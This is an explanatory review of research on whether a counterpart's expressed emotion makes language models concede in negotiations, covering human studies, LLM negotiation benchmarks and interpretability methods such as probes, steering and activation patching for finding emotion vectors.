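# Internal emotion representations and concessions in language models

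## What does it mean to say that a counterpart's emotion makes a language model concede?

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to hold a conversation. Companies and individuals now use these models for tasks such as haggling over a price, answering a complaint, or keeping to a fact or company rule when a customer disputes it. The other party, called the counterpart, may be a person or another program, and may be friendly, distressed or furious. Researchers have begun to ask whether the counterpart's emotion leads the model to concede, meaning to move from its earlier position toward what the counterpart wants, and whether something inside the model that represents the emotion is responsible.

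Language models already haggle this way. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings. One agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle for about $75. The buyer's agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, mentioned worn-out boots, described wiping away a tear and offered $55.

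Suppose a language model is selling a used bicycle for $200. A buyer writes that the tyres are worn and the chain needs replacing, and offers $150. The model lowers its price to $185. The conversation is then run again from the start. The buyer mentions the same faults and makes the same offer, but this time he is angry, calls the price ridiculous and accuses the seller of wasting his time. The model lowers its price to $165. It conceded $15 after the neutral message and $35 after the angry one, and the question is what caused the $20 difference.

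Most people would report this by saying that the buyer's anger made the model concede. That sentence contains four claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### Four claims about the bicycle

The behavioural claim is that the buyer's anger changes the size of the concession. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals, by running many conversations that differ in emotion and comparing the outcomes. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), for example, uses 36 pairings of a buyer's emotion with a seller's. Holding everything else fixed is hard, because an angry message such as "You are wasting my time" also hints that the buyer is about to walk away, which gives any seller a good reason to cut the price. A single pair of runs proves little, because models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the same message can get an offer of $165 once and $180 the next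 time.

The representation claim is that the model has an internal state that stands for the buyer's anger. Prices alone cannot establish this. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a system's inputs and outputs are poor evidence about its internal mechanism, since a person and a model can reach the same result by quite different means. For example, a human seller might drop the price to make the shouting stop, while a model might do so because it learned from its training text that low numbers tend to follow the word "ridiculous", with no internal state that corresponds to anger in general. To rule that out, researchers have to look for a state that appears across different expressions of anger (capital letters, icy politeness, sarcasm) but not when a message is merely long or blunt.

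Even if researchers find a representation of the buyer's emotion inside the model, it may have no effect on what the model does. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. The intervention claim is therefore that changing the emotion representation changes the concession. Testing it means turning the representation up or down while the model runs and keeping the buyer's message the same.

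The mediation claim is that the angry message affects the price by changing the model's anger representation. People usually mean this when they say that anger made the model concede. A successful intervention on the representation doesn't establish this claim. Turning up the representation could lower the price even if the message itself had lowered it by another route, such as an estimate that the buyer will leave. Researchers also need to show that the message changes the representation, and that the extra $20 shrinks when they hold the representation at its neutral level.

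How much these claims differ depends partly on what "represent" means. Millière and Buckner, drawing on work by Harding, give three conditions from mainstream philosophical theories: an internal pattern must carry information about the thing, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be capable of error. An anger representation that met all three would sometimes respond to a buyer who was only joking, and the seller would lose money as a result. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also hold that an internal pattern must have a causal role to be comparable to a human concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error. It also objects to building a particular task into the definition, because this makes the resulting claims less general. A pattern that counts as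 representing anger in bicycle sales might have to be assessed again for refund disputes. On the weakest reading, a model represents anger if researchers can reliably read anger from its internal state. The representation claim then doesn't imply that the model uses this information, so the intervention claim needs separate evidence.

### From the message to the price

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the angry message arrives as a sequence of perhaps forty tokens. The model generates its reply one token at a time, with each token drawn from its predictions about what is likely to come next. It generates the price the same way, so a concession amounts to more probability on the tokens of a lower figure when the model reaches the price.

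The model passes the buyer's words through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to produce that number. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then revises the lists in two steps, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, so the list for "$150" can include information from "ridiculous" a few words before. A feed-forward step then revises each token's list separately.

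The running list for a token is the residual stream. Layers add to it instead of writing a fresh one. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Whatever an early layer contributes about the buyer's tone can therefore still be present many layers later, when the model produces the price.

An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. A model with fifty layers produces 2,000 activations for the forty tokens of the angry message. In a large model, each activation is thousands of numbers long, and nobody can see anger just by looking at the numbers.

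Nor is there usually one number that goes up when a buyer gets cross. As Millière and Buckner explain, networks tend to spread a concept over many numbers and to reuse the same numbers for other concepts. Researchers look for directions instead. If an activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction is a line of travel through that space, and the hope is that moving along it means more anger and little else. A common recipe is subtraction:

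v = average activation over angry texts − average activation over texts without anger

The result, v, is an emotion vector for anger. In the bicycle sale, one would check whether the angry message produces activations further along v than the neutral one does.

A language model does not necessarily have a single anger direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim about such a direction is well defined only for a specific model, location within it, definition of the feature and dataset. A vector that researchers derive from short stories at one layer may not be the one that matters ten layers later when the model reads a stranger's complaint about a bicycle chain.

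### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple calculation that turns an activation into a score. The most basic kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from labelled examples or from the emotion vector itself. A working anger probe, applied at the end of each of the two bicycle messages, gives the angry one a higher score.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a standard reference on the method, points out that it is less clear what a high score shows. The probe may be detecting exclamation marks rather than anger. It may also have learned to recognise anger from its own training examples instead of finding a representation the model already had, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise. Even a sound reading shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the model's concessions. Probes therefore bear on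 the claim that the model represents the counterpart's emotion. The other tools test whether that representation affects concessions by changing the activations and checking whether the price changes.

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs, so an activation x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. An experimenter could show the model the neutral message, add the anger vector, and see whether the price falls from $185 toward $165. A drop would support the intervention claim, but the vector may encode more than anger. If the angry texts used to compute v were also urgent, steering would add urgency too, which may have caused the drop.

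To ablate the anger direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along v and run the angry message again. If the model still drops to $165, the extra concession apparently did not need that direction. If the price goes back up to $185, the concession probably did need it, unless the removal damaged something else that affects the price. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

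Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. The experimenter saves the activations from the angry message, then runs the neutral message and swaps in the saved ones at a chosen layer and token. If the patched run ends at $170, the swap has reproduced $15 of the $20 gap. The experimenter can also put neutral activations into the angry run. The swapped activations are sufficient for the extra cut if adding them to the neutral run produces it, and necessary if replacing them in the angry run removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

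The choice of messages determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, and swapping in activations from an Italian version locates where it stores the language. Similarly, if the angry buyer also mentions a cheaper bicycle down the road, the experiment will pick up the effect of the cheaper bicycle along with that of the anger.

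Even with well-matched messages, copying a whole activation transfers everything in it that differs between the two runs. Testing the mediation claim requires a narrower intervention, such as swapping only the part of the activation that lies along the emotion vector. Another refinement is path patching, which *MURANO* (2026) describes as following the information that passes from one chosen component to another. Researchers often use the tools in sequence. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of pleasant and unpleasant emotion in language models, patches every layer in turn to find the one that matters most, then takes its steering vectors from that layer.

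### Whose anger?

So far, "the emotion" has meant the anger that the buyer expresses. This anger is a property of the message and may not match what anyone feels. The buyer may be bluffing, and the cowboy who wiped away a tear in the office market was software carrying out a request.

The model may also attribute an emotion to its own character. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Assistant, the persona that answers users, as a character that the model writes, much as a novelist would. Anthropic's plainer companion article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor. The bicycle seller is such a character. While the buyer rages, the model might represent the seller as calm, frightened or sorry about the tyres, and the price the seller accepts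 might differ in each case.

The text that the model writes also has an emotional tone, which readers of the conversation can judge. "I completely understand your frustration" is warm, whatever the model represents about the person supposedly saying it. Readers cannot tell from a courteous reply whether the model represented the buyer as angry or the seller as afraid.

Confusing the counterpart's emotion with the model's own can make an experiment produce the opposite of the intended effect. A researcher might steer with an anger vector while the model writes its reply, hoping to imitate the effect of an angry buyer. This could instead produce an angry seller, who might well refuse to go below $195. Instructing the model to play an irritated seller has the same problem, since it changes the seller's emotion rather than the buyer's.

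Where in the text researchers measure emotion representations matters for the same reason. Sofroniew and colleagues try to separate the user's emotion from the one the model is preparing for its own character by comparing measurements at the punctuation near the end of the user's message with measurements at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

### Why representing anger is not feeling it

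All four claims could be true of a model that feels nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues give a reason to expect a program that predicts text to represent emotions, which is that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so tracking frustration improves the predictions. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, the seller and a character in a novel, and it doesn't require the program to be frustrated.

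Human emotion involves more than the concept of an emotion and its effect on behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues also include its basis in the brain, its effects on the body and the experience itself. Probes and steering provide evidence about the concept and the behaviour. The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They leave open whether models experience emotion, as does Anthropic's companion article.

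A model's representation of a counterpart's emotion is even further from a feeling of its own, because the emotion belongs to someone else. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is furious and take $20 off the price because of it, while staying in a good mood.

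## Do language models concede more to an emotional counterpart in a negotiation?

Psychologists studied anger in negotiations long before anyone tested its effect on language models. In their experiments, people conceded more to an angry negotiator than to a happy one, which provides a prediction to test in models. Most of the work on models does not yet meet the standard of evidence set by those experiments.

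### Anger and happiness between people

Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, asked participants to sell a consignment of mobile phones by computer. The sellers negotiated the price, warranty and service contract with a buyer they believed was another person. The buyer was a program that made everyone the same offers over six rounds. Only its messages about the seller's proposals differed. Some sellers read that the buyer was angry, some that the buyer was happy, and some read nothing about emotion.

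Because the offers never varied, only the messages could explain any difference in the sellers' concessions. Sellers conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one. A second experiment suggested that sellers used the emotion to guess the buyer's limit, the worst terms he would accept, and adjusted their demands to fit. When the buyer's offers were improving quickly, his emotion made no difference, presumably because sellers could judge his limit from the offers.

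Later studies found limits to the effect. Van Kleef, De Dreu, Pietroni and Manstead (2006), in *Power and Emotion in Negotiation*, found that negotiators in a weak position gave way to anger while those in a strong position mostly did not. Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), in *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations*, found that showing anger one doesn't feel can backfire. Counterparts trusted the faker less and demanded more. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) found that people also concede to anger from animated computer characters, and that they conceded more to a character that looked angry than to one that looked happy.

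Van Kleef combined this work into a theory called emotions as social information (EASI), which describes two ways one person's emotion can affect another's behaviour. The first is inference. If a buyer is furious at a price of $185, the seller may conclude that the buyer's limit is far lower and that holding out will lose the sale. The second is an emotional reaction, in which the seller takes offence and refuses to lower the price. Both effects reverse when the buyer is happy. The seller infers that the price is already acceptable and has no reason to cut it, but may like the buyer and want to be generous.

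Anger can therefore lead to larger or smaller concessions. According to the theory, inference matters more when people are motivated and have time to think about what the emotion means. Reactions matter more when people lack the motivation or time, or when the emotion seems out of place. A language model could make the inference without feeling anything, by treating the anger as a sign that the buyer is about to leave.

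### Angry buyers who walk away

*Deal Me Maybe*, from August 2026, tests whether language models concede more to an emotional counterpart by having two copies of the same model bargain as buyer and seller. Each side is given one of six conditions (anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral), which makes 36 pairings. They bargain over 350 real products, from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. With five models, two buyer budgets and three runs of every combination, there are 378,000 negotiations in total.

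The seller is given the wholesale cost and instructed not to sell below it. The buyer has a secret budget. In each round, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts, rejects or makes a counter-offer, until someone ends the negotiation or the rounds run out. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, extracts the seller's price from each message, and another copy determines whether the buyer has accepted.

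Happy buyers closed 28.91% of their negotiations, neutral buyers 15.33%, surprised buyers 13.09%, sad buyers 6.35%, fearful buyers 3.52% and angry buyers 0.39%. The seller's emotion mattered less, with deal rates ranging from 5.95% for angry sellers to 17.98% for surprised ones.

These figures mostly describe how an emotion prompt affects the agent that receives it. The buyer decides whether to accept the deal, and angry buyers rejected it in 87.19% of their negotiations and ran out of rounds in another 12.42%. Rejecting the deal is a fair imitation of an angry customer, but it gives little evidence of how a seller treats one. The human experiments measured how people responded to an emotional counterpart.

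Another complication is that each emotional agent's prompt included both a label, such as "Emotion: ANGER", and an instruction on how to behave. The one for anger reads "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." The paper gives one such instruction per emotion, and their wording suits a seller, since buyers don't receive discount requests. Low deal rates might therefore reflect the instruction to be firm rather than anything about anger.

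The researchers checked this using prompts without the instructions. Averaging their results across the six seller emotions gives a deal rate of 0.41% for angry buyers and 28.87% for happy ones, almost identical to the original rates. The word "anger" seems to be enough to make a model leave without a deal. However, the emotion-only results cover only deal rates, so they don't show whether sellers still cut their prices faster for angry buyers when the instructions are removed.

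The budgets also lower every deal rate. A buyer on the high budget had 20% more than the retail price, enough to pay in full without haggling. A buyer on the low budget had 80% of the wholesale cost, which is below the lowest price the seller could accept, so no legitimate deal was possible in that half of the trials. The low budget tested whether agents would recognise a hopeless negotiation, but the headline rates average over both halves. If every deal came from the half where one was possible, happy buyers closed about 58% of those negotiations and angry buyers about 0.8%. The contrast remains, but its meaning changes, because angry buyers were turning down goods they could comfortably afford.

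It is less clear that the messages conveyed the intended emotions. According to the text, seven human annotators agreed with the intended emotion between 71.94% and 86.31% of the time. But nearly the same range appears in a table whose caption describes human judgements of whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or carried on.

All five models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) showed the same ordering of angry and happy buyers, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. These models were old by August 2026, though, and newer ones may not behave the same way.

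### Did sellers really cut faster for angry buyers?

*Deal Me Maybe* measures the seller's concessions by the concession slope, the average amount by which the seller lowers the price per round. It has one version in dollars and another divided by the retail price, so that a house and a shampoo bottle are comparable. Its summary gives normalised slopes of 0.131 for angry buyers and 0.045 for happy ones, though its results section gives 0.127 for anger. Taken literally, the summary figures mean that sellers facing angry buyers cut their price by 13.1% of retail per round, nearly three times the rate for happy buyers.

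The normalised figures still seem to give expensive products far more weight than cheap ones. The dollar slopes for angry buyers average $196,000 across the five models. Dividing that by the normalised figure of 0.131 gives about $1.5 million, and the other normalised figures give the same divisor. So the calculation seems to average the dollar cuts first and divide by a single average price. A $100,000 cut on a house then counts as much as ten thousand $10 cuts on office supplies. Of the 350 products, 250 are groceries, toiletries, office supplies and other household goods, so they hardly affect the result.

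Averaging over rounds causes a different problem. Every intermediate price cancels out of the sum, which leaves:

concession slope = (first price − last price) ÷ number of rounds

A longer negotiation lowers the slope even if the seller gives up just as much. Suppose a seller plans to cut the price by $10, then $5, then $2, then $1, and then hold. If an angry buyer leaves after three rounds, the seller has cut $17, a mean of $5.67 per round. If a patient buyer stays for twelve rounds, the seller has cut $18, a mean of $1.50 per round. The slope makes the angry buyer look almost four times as successful, even though the seller followed the same plan with both and gave the patient buyer a dollar more.

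Negotiations with angry buyers were much shorter, averaging 6.08 rounds against 13.57 for happy buyers. Multiplying each model's slope by its average number of rounds gives a rough estimate of the total cut.

| Model | Angry buyer: cut per round × rounds | Happy buyer: cut per round × rounds | Ratio of slopes | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | $91k × 7.47 = $680k | $42k × 13.88 = $583k | 2.2 | 1.17 |
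| GPT-4o-mini | $238k × 4.12 = $981k | $77k × 11.73 = $903k | 3.1 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $270k × 3.31 = $894k | $83k × 10.82 = $898k | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $171k × 5.33 = $911k | $67k × 13.96 = $935k | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $210k × 10.17 = $2,136k | $70k × 17.48 = $1,224k | 3.0 | 1.75 |

The dollar totals are too high, because multiplying two averages overstates the total when the negotiations with the steepest cuts are also the shortest. Even so, comparing the totals gives a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that anger leads to much larger concessions. For four of the five models, the totals are within 17% of each other. Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a large difference after accounting for the length of the negotiations. A better test would compare how far sellers had lowered their prices by the same round, say the third, before most angry buyers had left.

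Two other results in the paper support this interpretation. Sellers given the anger prompt, which told them to resist discount requests, had the steepest slope of any seller emotion (0.118, against 0.037 for happy sellers). It is more plausible that anger on either side mostly ends the conversation early than that this instruction made sellers generous. Also, angry buyers who closed a deal got a discount of essentially zero, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers and 17.4% for fearful ones. The slope and the discount are both calculated from the first and last price, so a steep slope and a zero discount can't describe the same negotiations. The slopes must include the failed negotiations, in which the seller's concessions were worth nothing to the buyer.

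### Emotional buyers against sellers with no emotion prompt

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler prompt. The buyer's only emotional instruction was a line such as "You feel [angry]". The seller had none, so any emotional influence on it had to come through the conversation. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller, covering all nine pairings. They bargained over 20 items priced between $50 and $5,000, taken from a data set of Craigslist listings.

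Buyers prompted with a constant negative emotion often saved more than buyers with no emotion prompt, but the effect depended on which model was the seller. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust and hardly responded to sadness or fear. DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini-2.5-Pro barely responded to any of these emotions. Anger therefore does not have one fixed effect on language models.

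Savings in this experiment are the gap between the seller's opening price and the agreed price, so they can be measured only when there is a deal. Long and colleagues also found that positive emotions led to more deals and negative ones to more breakdowns. If an angry buyer reaches deals with flexible sellers but not stubborn ones, his average savings would look good even if his anger never lowered a seller's price.

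EvoEmo's main purpose was to find a sequence of emotions that works better than a single constant emotion. Each candidate strategy is a table of probabilities for switching from one emotion to another between turns, such as from anger to sadness. The program runs negotiations with many candidates, keeps the ones that save the most in the fewest rounds, and recombines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. Average savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal.

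This large gain may not come from emotion. The search also tuned how random the buyer's wording was, and the final test used the same opponents as the search. Trying many variations against a fixed opponent and keeping the best ones will usually find something that works. A search over emotionally neutral instructions, with the same number of attempts, would show how much of the improvement depends on emotion.

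*EmoDistill*, a follow-up from the same group (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gets closer to that control. They trained a small model with seven billion parameters to negotiate using 28 emotions. One component chooses the emotion for each turn, and the model learns to write a message that expresses it. The negotiations covered debt recovery, disaster rescue, surgery scheduling and a student's sleep schedule. The main score, utility, is the share of the possible gain that the agent wins, with a failed negotiation counting as zero.

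In debt recovery, a large model with no emotion prompt scored 5.0. Prompts that named a random emotion raised the score to 40.6, and the full trained system reached 72.2. In the other three settings, these prompts scored slightly below the unprompted large model (for example, 10.0 against 15.0 in disaster rescue). The trained system outscored the large model in every setting, but in disaster rescue it scored 30.0, while the same small model scored 37.9 without training. Each figure comes from 20 scenarios with wide spreads, often 40 points or more, so only the debt results show a clear difference.

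The researchers then removed emotion from both training and use. Utility in debt recovery fell from 72.2 to 38.4, mostly because the agent reached a deal in 50% of negotiations, down from 90%. When it did reach a deal, the emotion-free agent won 76.7% of the possible gain, compared with 80.2% for the full system. Emotion labels therefore made the trained agent more reliable at reaching agreement but had little effect on how much the other side conceded once it agreed.

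The improvement also cannot all be credited to emotion in the messages, because training rewarded ordinary bargaining skills too. A judge model rewarded concrete proposals, good use of the facts and offers close to the agent's target, and penalised vague or repetitive replies. The agent still scored 68.9 against two counterparts it had not trained with, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but only 13.3 against a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that weaker models are not easier to persuade this way.

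### Does warmth work better?

A friendly counterpart might win concessions where an angry one fails. The largest body of evidence comes from an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance.

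Warm agents kept the other side talking and reached more deals in every setting. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue against another, they also earned more for themselves overall. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got worse terms and dominant agents got better ones.

Even that last point needs care, because warm and cold agents close different deals. An agent that closes extra, less profitable deals can have worse average terms without conceding more on the others. Suppose two sellers each make six easy sales at a profit of $20 per sale, and the warm seller also makes three difficult sales at $5 each that the cold seller loses. The warm seller averages $15 per sale and the cold seller $20, but the warm seller earns $135 in total and the cold seller $120.

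The competition later grew to more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to use ruthless tactics and dismiss fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well when prompted to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it had learned to extract as much value as possible.

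That second prompt shows why the competition can't isolate the effect of warmth. "Therapist 2.0" was warm, but it was also attentive, strategic and quite greedy. The prompts differed in many ways besides warmth, including the skill of the people who wrote them, and warmth wasn't assigned at random, so the results are correlations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, who expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. This recalls the human work on power.

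### Choosing the price before the tone

In all the experiments with models so far, an emotion prompt could change the agent's offers as well as its tone. An angry buyer might open at $120 instead of $150, and a seller who then came down further might be responding to the lower offer rather than the anger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the model bargains with a program that sets its prices by a formula.

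At the start of each negotiation the program draws a secret limit, a level of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. When it receives an offer, it first works out whether to accept or walk away. If it does neither, it makes a counter-offer by moving part of the way toward its limit:

new price = old price − fraction × (old price − limit) + random noise

With the default settings and medium urgency, the fraction is 0.26 before any adjustment for stance or for the other side's recent moves. A program selling the bicycle at $200 with a limit of $150 would come down by about $13, to $187. It chooses a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing) only after setting the price. A language model, GPT-5.2, then turns the price, sentiment and posture into a message, which can sound friendly or hostile, but the model can't change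 the price.

Zhang and colleagues had the tested model negotiate against two pairs of counterparts. Both counterparts in a pair follow the same pricing rules, but one sends messages that reflect its stance, while the other's messages are always neutral and noncommittal. They measured the share of the available surplus that the tested model captured. If a buyer would pay up to $200 and a seller would accept as little as $150, the surplus is $50, and a buyer who pays $170 has captured 60% of it.

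All 13 models captured less when the messages were expressive. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or from 45 cents to about $3 in the $50 example. It was clearly distinguishable from chance for nine of the models. The losses are surprising because the expressive messages were honest. A conciliatory tone did tend to come from a conciliatory counterpart, so a good negotiator could have used it to hold out for more. The losses were not limited to poor negotiators, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in the test.

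The researchers then removed the counterpart's words and left only its prices. In negotiations that ended in a deal, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each captured about 4 points more of the surplus. Their rate of agreement hardly changed, so the gain came from better prices rather than a different mix of deals. The EvoEmo and MIT results don't distinguish between these two explanations. GPT-5 also did better without words in a related experiment. GPT-4o-mini's results moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, by amounts small enough to be noise. This is a reason to be cautious about results from the MIT competition, where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

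Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to warm messages leading models to concede too much and pressing ones making them brittle. The comparison supports the general claim that wording costs models money, but it doesn't establish either effect separately because it pools friendly, neutral and hostile messages. The expressive counterparts also varied their posture along with their sentiment. For example, a message that presses for a decision before a deadline conveys a threat as well as a mood. Most models did worst against a counterpart that is always negative and pressing, but that counterpart also follows harsher pricing rules.

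The penalty shrank when models had better information about an item's value. In a version built on 831 real Amazon products, the prompt included a reference price and market details, and all eleven models lost less to expressive messages than before. The median improvement was 4 points, which is large relative to the original penalty of 0.9 to 6.3 points. Similarly, the human sellers in the 2004 study ignored the buyer's mood when his offers were already informative. Models may rely on tone mainly when they have little other information about what the item is worth.

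TERMS-Bench could be adapted to test emotion by itself. Sentiment and posture are separate settings, so an experimenter could fix the posture at "holding" and change only the sentiment. The program would also need a fixed script of offers, because it currently responds to the tested model's moves, so two negotiations that start at the same price diverge once the model replies differently. Then a model would face the same $187 from a friendly seller and a hostile one, round after round, as the phone sellers did in 2004. None of the experiments described here has done this with a language model.

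## How are representations of emotion found inside a language model?

The negotiation experiments measured how models behaved, so they don't show whether anything inside the models represented the counterpart's anger. To look for such a representation, researchers need text whose emotion they know and a way to separate that emotion from everything else in the text. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they studied it. Several later papers reuse their method or dispute their conclusions.

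### From stories to an emotion vector

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a chef getting a harsh review. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. A story about an angry tenant could have him slam a door or crumple the notice, but it couldn't call him angry. Without this rule, the vector might detect only the word "angry" and miss the anger when a bicycle buyer writes "You are wasting my time". The stories also covered the same topics for every emotion. Evictions come up as often in the calm stories as in the angry ones, so the anger vector shouldn't end up detecting evictions.

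The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations at every layer. They averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token because the emotion may not be clear before then, and averaged again over all the stories for that emotion. From this they subtracted the average across all the emotions:

v(anger) = average activation over angry stories − average activation over stories for all emotions

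The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction, and anything that all the emotions share. The vector therefore separates anger from other emotions, but may be worse at separating an angry message from an unemotional one.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an AI for help with something like programming or a factual question. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept the top directions until these accounted for half of the variation. Since the dialogues are unemotional, those directions presumably reflect something other than emotion, and the researchers removed them from every emotion vector. For a direction n of length 1, the rule is:

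new v = v − (v · n) n

Here v · n means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, which gives the amount of v that lies along n.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers, and the average is (3, 1, 2) for the angry stories and (1, 1, 1) for all emotions. Subtracting gives v = (2, 0, 1). Now suppose the neutral dialogues vary mainly along the third axis, because it tracks how formal the writing is. Then n = (0, 0, 1) and v · n = 1, so removing that component leaves (2, 0, 0).

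The correction helps when the vector is used as a probe. Suppose an angry message produces the activation (4, 0, 1) and a formal question about delivery produces (1, 0, 6). With the uncorrected vector (2, 0, 1), their scores are 9 and 8, so the delivery question looks almost as angry as the angry message. With the corrected vector (2, 0, 0), the scores are 8 and 2. The correction mattered less in Claude than in this example, and the main findings held without it.

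This method produces a vector for any label, even one the model doesn't represent. For example, researchers could average the activations for stories written on a Tuesday, subtract the overall average and get a vector. They therefore need to test each vector on text they didn't use to make it.

### Does the vector respond to emotion or to words?

One test used 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a coworker took credit for the user's project and got promoted for it. In another, the user's dog died that morning. Sofroniew and colleagues took their readings at the colon after "Assistant", where the vector for the intended emotion was generally strongly active. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, probably because Claude was about to write something sympathetic. A reading at that point therefore mixes the user's situation with the tone of the coming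 reply.

In a second test, the user writes "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the number changes. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the readings shifted along the axis that separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. A vector that only detected sad or frightening words couldn't produce this shift, because the sentence contains the same words each time.

In another version of the message, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector responded more to 8,000 mg than to 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context. The user expresses no terror, and the researchers interpret the vector's response as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation rather than the user's expressed emotion. Similarly, if a buyer in a negotiation calmly mentions that he has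 found a cheaper bicycle, a fear vector might respond to the seller's prospects even though the buyer is not afraid.

The later layers also handled negation. When a user wrote about not feeling an emotion, the early layers still responded to the emotion word, but by the late layers the reading had dropped to almost nothing.

The researchers' vectors follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, and the reading changes as the text moves on. The researchers did not find a lasting mood. They also trained a separate probe to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The probe did well on examples like its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A model may not need a lasting mood, since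 attention can retrieve the buyer's outburst from earlier in the conversation whenever it becomes relevant.

### A map of emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the 171 emotion vectors. The vectors varied most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation. People had rated 45 of the emotions in an earlier psychological study, and positions along this direction correlated with their ratings of valence at r = 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Positions along the direction with the second-most variation correlated with arousal at r = 0.66. Psychologists have long used valence and arousal to describe human emotion.

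The researchers were not surprised by this, since they expected much simpler representations of the same stories, or even of the emotion words, to show a similar pattern. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides evidence that they were right. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, using the version trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the same instructions.

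Hollowell also ran the analysis on the model's token embeddings alone, without using any of its layers. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model starts with for each token, and it is the same whatever the surrounding text. Averaging the embeddings over each story ignores word order and context, so any structure that remains must come from the choice of words.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma 2 27B, embeddings only |
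|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

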